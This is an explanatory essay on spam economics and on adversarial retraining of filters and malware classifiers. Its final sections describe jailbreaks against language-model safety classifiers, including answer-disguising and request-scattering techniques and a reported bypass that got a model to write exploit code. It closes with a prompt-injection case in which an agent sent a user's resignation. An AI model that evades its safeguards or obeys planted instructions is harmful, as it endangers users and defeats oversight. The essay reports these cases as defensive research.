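Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million worldwide. Spam therefore does about $100 of harm for every dollar it earns. The true ratio is probably higher, since the estimate counts worldwide revenue but only American harm. The revenue figure also fits the Storm experiment fairly well. One industry estimate put spam at 120 billion messages a day in 2008, and at that volume $200 million a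 year is about $4.60 per million messages.

If spam earns so little, a modest increase in costs might make a spammer stop. Kanich and colleagues drew this conclusion from Storm, whose profit margin they thought was thin enough to be vulnerable to new defences.

### The McColo shutdown

McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California, hosted the control servers of several of the largest botnets. On 11 November 2008, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off after the journalist Brian Krebs showed them evidence of what it was hosting. Filtering companies estimated that worldwide spam fell by between two thirds and three quarters almost immediately. Spam returned to its earlier level by about March 2009.

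The shutdown disconnected the control servers but left the computers they controlled infected. Storm was built similarly, with a handful of master servers and a vast number of home and office machines that requested work. An operator whose botnet loses its servers can regain control with just a new host and some way for the machines to find it.

If spam fell by two thirds and then recovered steadily over four months, the shutdown prevented about 40 days' worth of normal spam. At 120 billion messages a day, that is nearly five trillion messages, a very large effect for a few phone calls and emails. People's inboxes would have improved much less, because filters already stopped most botnet spam. Of the Storm machines that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a single widely used blacklist. Machines that were listed only after the researchers saw them receive orders typically appeared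 within an hour and a half.

Domain names are another possible target, since the companies that register them can suspend them. Earlier suspensions did little lasting damage because spammers registered new names elsewhere.

### Closing the sellers' bank accounts

In 2011 a team from two University of California campuses published a three-month study of spam markets, which the news site Krebs on Security reported at the time. The researchers collected almost a billion spam links and traced 69,002 domains to 45 affiliate programmes selling medicines, software and replica goods. They then attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 were authorised, and their card issuer's records showed which bank was collecting the money.

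Only 13 banks appeared in those records. Three of them served the programmes behind more than 95% of the spam for these goods, and one, Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan, served those behind more than 60%. The 95% is a share of the spam, although Krebs on Security reported it as a share of the purchases. The researchers assumed that every website in a programme used the same bank as the sites where they had shopped, and their repeat purchases supported this with two small exceptions.

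Spammers also relied heavily on a few other companies. One Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains. Banks are a better target because they are harder to replace:

| What the spammer loses | Cost or delay of a replacement | Where to find one |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Under $1 when bought in bulk | About 900 registrars |
| Infected computers | $200 per 1,000 in Western countries, $5 to $10 per 1,000 in Asia | Millions of machines |
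| Web host that ignores complaints | From $30 a month | Thousands of hosting companies |
| Account for taking card payments | At least five days, often weeks | Few banks willing to take the risk |

The researchers kept buying for four months after the study ended. Many programmes still used the same bank. Those that had switched used other banks from the original group, except for one new bank, also in Azerbaijan. This supports the claim that sellers had few alternatives, but it was a weak test because brand owners had not yet begun complaining in large numbers.

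The team proposed that American banks refuse card payments to any bank known to serve spam shops. A few test purchases would be enough to keep the list of these banks current, and a bank could be added faster than sellers could open accounts elsewhere. Using purchase records from GlavMed, a large pharmacy programme, Krebs on Security concluded that relatively few card-issuing banks would have to take part. American banks were already refusing some online gambling payments.

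Brand owners instead used a slower method, making test purchases, tracing the accounts and complaining to the card networks. Slashdot's *Visa and MasterCard Take Fight To Scammers* quotes Krebs's report that 12 banks had processed most of the test purchases and that the networks typically closed an account within a month of a complaint.

If a seller's account survives for 30 days and a new one takes five to get, he can't take payments for five days in every 35, and he can avoid even that by keeping a spare account. Lost trading days are only part of the damage, because companies that provide accounts to risky merchants hold back some of the takings and keep them if there is trouble. Each closure may also leave fewer banks willing to deal with him.

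The trade in pirated software suffered quickly. Savage (2013), a member of the California team, collected notices that sellers posted after Microsoft began complaining about merchants in November 2011. On 20 November, one seller told its advertisers that its accounts had suddenly been frozen and that it was temporarily turning away software customers. Two days later, another closed its affiliate programme while it looked for a new bank. In January 2012, a leading affiliate wrote that the sun was setting on the trade. Forum posts can exaggerate, and these cover only two months, but the sellers had no obvious reason to publicise their own difficulties.

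Software was an unusually easy case. The 2011 study found that two banks, in Latvia and Russia, handled all the payments for it, and Microsoft, as the owner of the copied products, had a clear right to complain. Nobody has a similar right to complain about herbal pills, which are largely unregulated, and selling unlicensed copies of medicines may not be illegal in the bank's country.

For *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues followed the banking arrangements of pharmacy and software programmes for two years, using their own purchases and the account closures that brand owners and card networks brought about. The study also covers the sellers' countermeasures, which continued after it. A 2016 USENIX conference talk described card-processing services that specialise in withstanding complaints. Brand owners had stepped up their efforts, and shops selling counterfeit electronics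 and luxury goods were still in business but had to pay for these services to stay profitable.

Sellers can also use fraud checks to spot investigators' test purchases. Almost half of the California team's failed orders were with one organisation, ZedCash, and the researchers suspect that they had ordered so much from it that they triggered its fraud checks.

A similar approach works on the supply of fake accounts, which spammers buy in bulk. Google (2015) reported that it had made its accounts 30% to 40% more expensive on the black market by studying each step needed to register them in bulk. It did not say how long the higher price lasted.

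### Rules for bulk senders

Email originally had no check on who sent a message, so a spammer could put any address in the "From" line. Three later standards add checks. SPF lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. DKIM adds a digital signature that the receiving server can check. DMARC requires the domain that passed one of these checks to match the one in the "From" line, and lets the domain's owner say what should happen to mail that fails.

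For years many honest senders did not use the three email authentication standards, so a provider that rejected all unauthenticated mail would have lost much wanted mail. In February 2024 Gmail began to require all three from anyone sending it more than 5,000 messages a day. These senders also had to offer one-click unsubscribing for marketing mail and keep the share of their messages that users reported as spam below 0.3%. Yahoo introduced similar rules the same month.

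Google later said that unauthenticated messages sent to Gmail users had fallen by 65%, with 265 billion fewer in 2024. That is about 725 million fewer a day, seven times the extra spam that Google said its 2019 models blocked.

The two figures measure different things, however. Much of the unauthenticated mail was presumably newsletters and receipts from firms that then adopted the standards and kept sending. Spammers can adopt them too, because authentication shows only which domain sent a message, and anyone can buy a domain for about a dollar and sign spam with it correctly. Attackers can also send through a genuine service, as with the Jira warning in Virus Bulletin's 2026 test.

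The rules should therefore be judged on how much harder they make impersonation and how much they improve the filter's evidence. Once most honest bulk mail is signed, a missing signature is stronger evidence of spam, and each signed domain builds up a record that the filter can use. Spammers can't get round the rules by rewording their messages, so this part of the gain should last. Measuring it would require counts of spam in inboxes before and after February 2024, which Google's figures for unauthenticated mail do not provide.

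### Laws and lawsuits

The early statutes regulated advertisers more than criminals. A European Union directive of 2002 required companies to get people's consent before sending them marketing emails. The American CAN-SPAM Act, in force since January 2004, permits unsolicited advertising if senders identify themselves honestly, give a postal address and let recipients opt out.

Neither law visibly reduced the volume of spam. Figures from Brightmail and Cormack show it still growing when the American act took effect and in the two years afterwards. Honest marketers had to change their habits, but Storm's operators were already breaking the law by infecting other people's computers and were unlikely to follow a rule about postal addresses.

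Enforcement against particular businesses can do more. In October 2008 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, announced that it had shut down a large international spam network and frozen its assets. The market survived, and two years later ZedCash's herbal pills alone accounted for about 15% of the spam that the California team classified.

Companies also sue, as Google did in June 2026 against an alleged scam operation. Such suits can succeed even if the defendants live abroad and never appear, because a court can order hosting and domain companies within its reach to cut them off. The effect is then similar to that of the McColo shutdown and depends on how quickly the operation can find new suppliers. Google's case is four months old, so it is too early to judge its effect.

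### Do these measures outlast classifier updates?

People who favour attacking the spam business argue that spammers respond to a filter update with a new trick, while losing a bank or a server does them lasting damage. There is some evidence for the first claim. Researchers spent about $5,000 on 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers and trained a classifier to recognise others registered in the same way. Twitter used it to suspend millions of accounts. Right afterwards, 90% of the accounts the researchers bought were suspended on arrival, but two weeks later only 50% were, and the sellers had not raised their prices.

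Measures against the spam business do not always outlast classifier updates. SpamAssassin's January 2007 release was still stopping almost all spam of the 2004 type three years later, while the effect of the McColo shutdown, the most dramatic of the measures against the business, wore off in about four months.

Measures against spam work better when they take away something that is hard to replace. Spammers can change their wording for nothing and replace domains and infected computers for very little, but few banks will accept risky merchants. Closing one merchant account also affects far more spam than blocking one message. RX-Promotion, a pharmacy programme with 10,585 domains and 160 million spam links in the California data, took its payments through Azerigazbank. The researchers spent at most $277 with any one programme to trace accounts like this.

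To keep up the pressure on payments, somebody has to keep making test purchases, tracing the payments and filing complaints, much as a filter's operator has to keep collecting and labelling the messages it missed. Sellers also adapt, as the specialised processors of 2016 show. But each round costs the defender little and the seller much more. The longest record of these payment closures covers two years, so it can't show whether that advantage lasts for a decade.

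Spam's share of email fell to a five-year low in 2012, the year after Microsoft's complaints began. The complaints may have contributed, but botnets were also shut down and filters improved in the same period, and nobody has separated the effects. Nobody has tested a payment measure and a filter update on comparable groups of spammers either. Researchers measure shutdowns by messages sent, filters by messages caught, and payment measures by accounts closed, so the results can't be compared directly.

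Payment pressure also affects only people who sell something by card. An investment scammer who talks a victim into a bank transfer doesn't need a merchant account.

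## When repeated retraining settles and when it does not

Banks, email providers and social networks retrain on data that their earlier classifiers helped shape. Once a bank refuses a certain kind of payment, thieves attempt it less often, and the next classifier learns from whatever they try instead. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues could not tell when such an exchange would settle. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which it does.

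"Performative Prediction" calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the thing it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper also lists fraud detection as an example, because thieves adapt to whatever system is in place.

### How a model changes its own data

θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, such as a filter's weight for each word. The distribution map D(θ) gives the data that will arrive once the operator deploys model θ. For a spam filter, D(θ) is the mix of spam and legitimate mail that people send while that filter is in service.

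Training looks for the model with the lowest average loss, a number that grows with the size of the model's errors. Repeated retraining therefore follows one rule:

next θ = the model with the lowest average loss on D(current θ)

A stable point is a model that this rule leaves unchanged, so an operator who reaches one can stop retraining.

Whether repeated retraining leads to a stable point depends on three quantities. The first, sensitivity (ε), measures how strongly the data react to the model. Perdomo and colleagues measure changes in the data by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the items in one set must move to turn it into the other. The data have sensitivity ε if changing the model by one unit never moves them by more than ε units. If spammers cut their use of a word by 0.3 units whenever the filter's weight for it rises by 1, and change nothing else,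 ε is 0.3.

The other two quantities describe the loss, which can be pictured as a curve over all possible values of θ, with its lowest point at the model that fits the data best. Strong convexity, γ, measures how sharply the curve bends upwards where it bends least. A large γ makes the curve a narrow bowl, while a small γ can leave it nearly flat, so that a slight change in the data moves the lowest point a long way. Smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the curve can change when the model or the data change by one unit.

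### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues proved that if ε is less than γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model.

To see why, suppose two models are a distance d apart. The data they produce differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss curve by at most βεd. Because that slope rises at a rate of at least γ everywhere, the curve's lowest point moves by at most βεd/γ. After one round of retraining, the two models are therefore at most (εβ/γ)d apart. If one of them is the stable point, retraining does not move it, so each round shrinks the other model's distance from it to at most εβ/γ times what it was.

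If each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by 0.5, ten rounds cut that distance to about a thousandth. With a factor of 0.9, the same reduction takes 66 rounds, or five and a half years for an operator who retrains monthly.

The condition cannot be weakened in general, because when ε equals or exceeds γ/β, Perdomo and colleagues can construct an example in which retraining never converges. They also show that the guarantee requires a curved loss. If the loss is a straight line, retraining can jump between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the data react to the model, because a sloped line is lowest at one end of its range. Operators can add curvature through regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, but the model then fits the current data somewhat less well.

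### A worked example

Suppose a model is a single number θ that predicts the average of some measurement, and deploying it makes the true average 10 + kθ, where k describes how the data react. With squared-error loss, the best prediction is the average itself, so each retraining sets the next θ to 10 + kθ. β and γ are equal for this loss, so the theorem guarantees convergence when ε, which here is the absolute value of k, is below 1.

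| k | θ after each retraining, starting from 0 | Stable point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75, 19.375 … | 20 |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25, 6.875 … | 6.67 |
| −1 | 10, 0, 10, 0, 10 … | 5 |
| −1.5 | 10, −5, 17.5, −16.25, 34.375 … | 4 |

The stable point solves θ = 10 + kθ, which gives 10/(1 − k). The data follow the prediction when k is positive, as with the borrower and the interest rate, and move away from it when k is negative, as when spammers drop a word the filter has learned. At k = −1 the stable point is 5, but an operator who starts anywhere else never reaches it. At k = −1.5 each round of retraining takes the model further from the stable point.

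An operator can reduce these swings by moving θ only halfway to the new average each time. With k = −1, the model then moves from 0 to 5 and stays there. With k = −1.5, it moves to 5, 3.75 and 4.06 and settles at 4. Moving halfway amounts to training on all past data, with each round counting half as much as the one after it. This fits the suspicion that the filter in the simulation by Dalvi and colleagues kept cycling because its training left out earlier rounds. With this method, the model settles for any k between −3 and 1. The method doesn't help when k is 1 or more, because the data then move at least as far as the model in the same direction.

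Some reactions are so abrupt that no stable point exists. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model is a number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is always 1 if θ is below ½ and always 0 otherwise. One can read θ as a filter's estimate of the probability that a message containing a certain word is spam. While the estimate is below ½, the filter delivers such messages, so spammers use the word and retraining raises the estimate to 1. The filter then blocks these messages, only honest senders keep using the word, and retraining lowers the estimate to 0. The sensitivity is infinite, since an arbitrarily small change in θ around ½ reverses the data. Real spammers don't all switch at the same moment, which should soften the jump.

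### Why a stable point can have a high error rate

A stable model does better than any other model on the data it produces. A different model might still do better once deployed, because it would produce different data. Suppose a provider can choose between filters A and B, which block the same small share of legitimate mail. The table gives the share of spam that each would miss.

| | Spam that arrives while A is in service | Spam that arrives while B is in service |
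|---|---|---|
| Missed by A | 10% | 3% |
| Missed by B | 15% | 4% |

Filter A is stable because it misses less than B of the spam that arrives while A is in service, so retraining keeps A. Filter B would be the better choice, because it would miss only 4% in service. But retraining on the spam that arrives while B is in service would select A, which misses 3% of that spam. Spammers would then adjust to A, and the miss rate would rise to 10% and stay there. Perdomo and colleagues would call B the optimal point, meaning the model with the lowest loss on the data that arrives while it is in use.

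Once repeated retraining reaches a stable point, further retraining no longer lowers the error, but that error may still be higher than the lowest the operator could have achieved with the same features and the same opponents.

The stable and optimal models are close together when the data react weakly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that they are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the loss can change when a data item moves by one unit. They give the example of a biased coin whose bias shifts towards the prediction. For one choice of numbers, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads, which matches the true chance. The optimal model predicts 83% when the true chance is 77%. This exaggeration makes the coin more predictable, but it lowers the average squared error only from 0.188 to 0.183.

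In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) report that when data react strongly to the model, the stable model and the optimal one can be far apart, even for simple maps from model to data. In that case, retraining provably ends at a worse model than the best available. An operator can check whether a model is stable by retraining once and seeing whether it changes, but to check that it is optimal, they would have to know how the data would react to every other model.

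### Opponents who invent new methods

The theorem assumes that the distribution map "remains fixed and does not change over time", as Perdomo and colleagues put it. If an operator deploys the same model in two different years, the same data must arrive both times. This assumption covers a good deal of evasion, because the map can include every trick that spammers already know and would use against a given filter, but it doesn't cover tricks that nobody has thought of yet. For example, a filter from 2002 put back into service in 2006 would have faced image spam, which spammers only started sending in 2005.

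The map can also change between rounds. In the worked example, retraining with k = 0.5 converged to 20. If new methods raise the average by 1 every round, the average in round t becomes 10 + t + 0.5θ. Starting from 0, retraining now gives 10, 16, 20, 23, 25.5 and 27.75. The model never settles, and eventually rises by about 2 a round. Each new model is then about 2 too low for the data it is used on. If the operator stops retraining, the shortfall grows by 1 every round.

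This is keeping pace, and it occurs although the reaction to the model meets the theorem's condition in every round.

With a fixed map, the updates shrink towards zero (10, 5, 2.5), while with a moving map they level off at 2. An operator could therefore check its own retraining records for convergence, provided that random variation between batches of data was not larger than the updates. The SpamAssassin record, in which rules kept losing their effect, looks more like the moving map.

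New methods may also show up in features that the model doesn't measure, and retraining can then converge promptly to a poor filter.

### Weaker conditions

Several results since 2020 relax the other assumptions. Many current filters are neural networks, whose loss has many dips rather than one. For such losses, Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a result by Li and Wai in which retraining in small steps reaches models where the slope of the loss is nearly zero. Such a model changes little with further retraining, but it may not be the best fit to its own data.

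Mofakhami and colleagues instead measured how strongly the data react to a model's outputs rather than its parameters. The loss then has to be strongly convex only in the outputs, a condition that neural networks satisfy much more easily. This version is also closer to how spammers behave, since they see whether a message arrived but not the filter's weights. However, it needs a stricter measure of distance between data sets than the earth mover's distance, under which convergence can fail.

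The original theorem also assumes that people finish reacting before the next retraining. Brown and colleagues let the data depend on both the previous round and the current model, and found that retraining still converges under similar conditions. Slow reactions can even help. In the worked example, if only half of the spammers react in each round, the average moves only halfway, and the cases k = −1 and k = −1.5 settle at 5 and 4, just as they did when the operator moved halfway. Guerra and colleagues suggested that some spammers keep using old bulk-mail software for years, so a slow reaction is realistic.

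Spammers write to the customers of many providers at once, so their behaviour depends on several filters, and each provider retrains its own separately. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that such systems can also reach an equilibrium if the data change little enough in response to the filters, but can become chaotic in one model with a shared population. A change to another provider's filter could therefore remove a stable point for Gmail.

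For a map that changes over time, the only method mentioned is an algorithm by Wood and colleagues that keeps adjusting the model as new data come in. In the example with the rising average, no algorithm could do more than follow the target, because it never stops moving.

### What nobody has measured

It is unclear whether any real filter satisfies the condition, because nobody has measured ε for spam or fraud. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no data set recorded by deploying a series of models and observing the reaction to each. Such an experiment would be expensive and sometimes unethical, and it would cover only the models deployed.

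Researchers add a simulated reaction to real data. Perdomo and colleagues used the records of 18,357 borrowers and a model that predicts default. Simulated applicants could alter three of the ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, and shifted each in proportion to the model's weight for it. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the reaction was weak but never settled when it was strong.

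They also tried a version that takes one small step per round instead of retraining fully. It settled when reactions were weak, even though none of the reactions they tested was weak enough for the theorem about this version to apply. Retraining can therefore settle even when the theorem's condition isn't met, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

The basic theorem also assumes unlimited data. With a finite sample in each round, retraining gets within a chosen distance δ of the stable point if ε is less than half of γ/β and the sample is large enough. The sample size that guarantees this grows like 1/(εδ) raised to the number of dimensions in the data. With εδ at 0.1 and ten dimensions, it is proportional to ten billion. The guarantee has no practical use for a filter that tracks the counts of 500 different words, although retraining may still settle with far less data.

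### Retraining on simulated attacks

An operator can also retrain on simulated attacks, as Dalvi and colleagues had in effect done for one type of filter. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, proposed a procedure that works with any classifier and any simulated attacker:

1. Train the classifier on the labelled messages.
2. For each spam message, let the simulated attacker look for the best disguise against this classifier.
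3. Add every disguise that is not already in the training data, and train again.
4. Stop when the attacker finds nothing new.

If each feature can take only a limited number of values, the number of possible disguises is also limited. Each round adds at least one new disguise to the training data and removes none, so the procedure must end and cannot cycle as the spam game did. In the reported tests, it stopped after 5 to 20 rounds.

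When the retraining stops, the training data contain the simulated attacker's best disguise of every spam message against the final classifier. Suppose the classifier gets 12 messages wrong in this enlarged collection. The attacker then cannot make it fail on more than 12 of the original messages, because every such failure is already counted among the 12. Training on the enlarged collection therefore lowers an upper limit on the damage the attacker can do.

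The limit applies only to the training messages and to the attacker in the simulation. Finding the best disguise exactly is often too hard, so Li and colleagues used a search that changes one feature at a time from several random starting points. They acknowledge that real attackers may find better disguises, in which case the limit no longer holds. It also fails if the operator removes some of the added examples to restore the original balance of spam and legitimate mail.

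On a collection of Enron email, the retraining procedure did nearly as well as a method that calculates the best possible defence. The retraining procedure handled 2,000 features, while the other method cannot handle more than about 30. Accuracy on ordinary messages did not drop noticeably.

Li and colleagues also tested the retraining procedure on human evaders. In an earlier experiment, volunteers had tried to rewrite ten spam and phishing emails to get them past a filter, and the experimenters had modeled how the volunteers did it. After retraining against this model, a filter caught more of the volunteers' actual rewrites. This is weak evidence about spammers in general, because there were only ten emails and the model came from the same experiment as the rewrites. The volunteers were also much less effective than the automated attacks, so a filter that withstands those attacks may be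 tougher than it needs to be against people working by hand, though spammers can automate too.

### Malicious PDF files

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) compares retraining malicious-PDF classifiers on a real attack with retraining them on an imitation that takes less computation. The real attack, EvadeML, randomly inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a malicious file, runs each variant in an isolated environment to check that it still does harm, and builds new variants from the most successful ones for up to 20 generations. Robustness is the share of 100 malicious test files that EvadeML could not get past the classifier.

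The classifier SL2013 checks which of 6,087 structural elements are present in a file. Its robustness was 16% at first. The researchers ran EvadeML on 40 other malicious files, added the variants that got through to the training data, retrained, and repeated. After ten rounds EvadeML could no longer disguise any of the 40, and robustness on the test files had risen to 96%. The attack began to fail noticeably only after the sixth round.

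Running EvadeML is slow, so most research on robust classifiers uses an imitation that changes the classifier's numerical inputs without producing a file. Some of the resulting inputs do not correspond to any working document. Retraining SL2013 on this imitation raised its robustness to only 62%.

Tong and colleagues then improved the imitation by identifying conserved features, which an attacker cannot change on their own without breaking the attack. SL2013 has eight, such as the element that makes a file run a program when someone opens it. When the imitation was not allowed to touch these eight, retraining raised robustness to 87%. The results for all the classifiers were:

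| Classifier | Before retraining | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained on the imitation | Imitation with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost (successor to SL2013) | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate, features as numbers | 2% | 96% | 100% | – |
| PDFRate, features as yes or no | 100% | not needed | 100% | 100% |

The imitation did badly only on the two classifiers that look at a file's structure. On PDFRate, which looks at a file's contents and details such as its size, it worked at least as well as the real attack. Replacing PDFRate's numeric features with yes-or-no ones raised its robustness from 2% to 100% without retraining, a larger gain than any classifier got from ten rounds of retraining. Hidost was designed partly to resist evasion, yet it started out weaker than its predecessor.

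Retraining with EvadeML reduced accuracy on ordinary files only slightly. With the plain imitation, Hidost caught noticeably fewer malicious files at false-positive rates below 1%, the range in which most operators want to work.

### Whether the gains carry over to other attacks

To see whether the 96% robustness against EvadeML would hold against other methods, Tong and colleagues tested the retrained classifiers on five other attacks. One of these, MalGAN, uses a neural network to choose harmless elements to add to a malicious file. The classifiers' robustness against MalGAN was 0% in most cases, even though MalGAN can only add elements, while EvadeML can also delete and swap them.

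The classifiers retrained on the imitation with conserved features held fixed scored 100% against MalGAN in every case. MalGAN's variants were lists of features, not finished files, though the researchers argue that the files would be easy to build. An attack that hides a malicious program inside a harmless document also defeated most of the classifiers retrained on EvadeML. Those retrained on the imitation generally did better against the other attacks.

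This is probably because EvadeML explores only the disguises that happen to work for it, and the classifier learns to recognise those. The imitation covers every combination of features that its rules allow, including many that no real attacker would produce. Training against it therefore blocks more of the possible evasions, provided that its rules reflect what attackers cannot change.

Conserved features alone do not make a filter safe. The researchers wrote an attack that spells important names in the file in hexadecimal codes, which the feature-extraction software didn't decode. Against this attack, a version of PDFRate using only conserved features dropped to 0%, while the version retrained on the imitation with those features fixed still scored 98%.

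For Android malware, by contrast, Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) found in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* that retraining on imitated attacks gave little or no protection against attacks that alter real apps, and sometimes made detection worse. The gap between classifiers retrained on imitated attacks and those retrained on real ones was as large as 96%. They also found that retraining on one real attack may help against others, the opposite of what happened with MalGAN.

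The choice of attacks may explain part of the disagreement. Two of the attacks that Berger and colleagues used against Drebin, an Android malware detector, both hide text by encoding it, so a classifier retrained on one is already partly prepared for the other. Their attackers also knew which features the detector used but could not test their apps against it, while EvadeML receives the classifier's score for every variant. Gains seem to carry over between attacks that work in similar ways, but neither study shows how a classifier would perform against an attack method unknown at the time.

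Tong and colleagues suggest that the presence of a link or attachment could serve as a conserved feature for spam. An advertiser who sells through a website needs a link, but a fraudster who asks the victim to reply or call a number needs neither.

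## The same loop in language-model safeguards

Companies that run AI chatbots also keep updating their safeguards against evasion. Most people who ask a chatbot about chemistry or computer security have honest reasons, but a few want to hurt somebody. Developers train the model to decline dangerous requests. Users find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get round this training, so some developers add classifiers that read the conversation and can stop it. A jailbreak resembles a disguised spam message because it must still work despite the disguise, by producing an answer the user can use.

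### Training classifiers on invented examples

Spam filters learn largely from messages that users report. Somebody who gets weapon instructions out of a chatbot will not report it, so Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, generates its own examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of rules in plain English. The rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers of both kinds. Software then translates and paraphrases them and applies known jailbreak techniques, while another model tries to invent new ones.

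Sharma and colleagues added harmless conversations to limit false positives and trained two classifiers. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. If a new danger appears, the developers can edit the rules and generate new training data without waiting for real cases. Biggio, Corona and colleagues recommended this proactive defence in 2014, and it has the same weakness here, because the examples cover only techniques that a person or a model has thought of.

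Real conversations supply some examples too. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each answer, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation and returns the type of harm, if any, and a priority for human review. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Zhang and colleagues say it revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed and helped them improve the other classifiers.

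The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so misuse that both overlook does not lower it. A 1% false-positive rate is also high when harmful conversations are rare. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, more than nine in ten flagged conversations will be harmless. That is acceptable for a tool that picks conversations for review, but not for one that blocks them.

### What each version stopped

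Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people, about 183 of whom were active, to try to make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for succeeding. Sharma and colleagues were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all such questions. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real product.

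The next version had a longer list of permitted topics and covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and used 23.7% more computation. People had spent thousands of hours attacking the earlier version, which was too strict to use, but the usable version had faced only automated attacks. The researchers prepared these attacks in advance, including some techniques absent from the training data, and did not adapt them to this classifier.

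Anthropic wrote in 2026 that participants in a bug bounty on the first generation had found one universal jailbreak. It may have been counting another contest or using a looser standard.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses two gaps exposed by further testing. Some attackers scattered a forbidden request among harmless material. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the question. Such disguises have a drawback for the attacker, as they did for the spammer simulated by Dalvi and colleagues. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one of these attacks and to 49% under another.

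The researchers replaced the request classifier with one that reads the answer together with the question. This stopped more attacks but took 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers. They then added a first-stage classifier that needed less compute, which checked all traffic and passed on about a tenth of it. The final version uses a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers inside the model while it writes, which takes almost no extra compute. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the final decision combines both scores. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they do better than two ordinary classifiers.

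A jailbreak counts as high-risk in the table if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Version | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Jailbreaks per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the old pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100% |
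| Question and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The cost certainly fell, but the fall in jailbreaks is less clear because the counts are so small. The three later versions had a combined 8 jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the old pair. The last improvement, from 8.8 to 5.1 per million, could easily be luck, since 198,000 attempts at the earlier rate would have produced only one or two jailbreaks. The rates are also harder to compare because the versions guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

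Anthropic describes the final refusal rate as 87% lower than the original system's 0.38%. It is only about a third lower than the old pair's rate in the table, and slightly higher than the rates of the two versions in between.

Contestants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the contest found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody had found one for the final version after about 1,700 hours. Each version was apparently harder to break than the original, but a year of results is not enough to tell whether the classifiers are approaching an error floor or keeping pace with attackers.

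### A reported bypass and its repair

A case from June 2026 shows one round of the loop in a commercial product. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers meant to stop people using it for cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

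Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also said that it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, meant to keep a user who gets slightly past the classifier from reaching anything dangerous. Sahami and colleagues had made the opposite choice for email in 1998, blocking only near-certain junk.

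Fortune (2026) reported that an Anthropic spokesperson had warned users they might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers against new threats. Later changes removed some of these errors. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that an update had cut switches to a weaker model after biology questions by about 85%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity for the next version.

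Part of the 60% came from a change in the rules, as with Meta's speech rules in 2025. Fable 5.1 is allowed to help users find vulnerabilities but not develop ways to exploit them.

### Prompt injection and the comparison with scams

Chatbots that can browse the web and send email for their users, called agents, are also vulnerable to prompt injection. In this attack, somebody hides instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page, hoping that it will follow them instead of its user's. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, demonstrated a case in which an agent was supposed to write an out-of-office reply but followed instructions in a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

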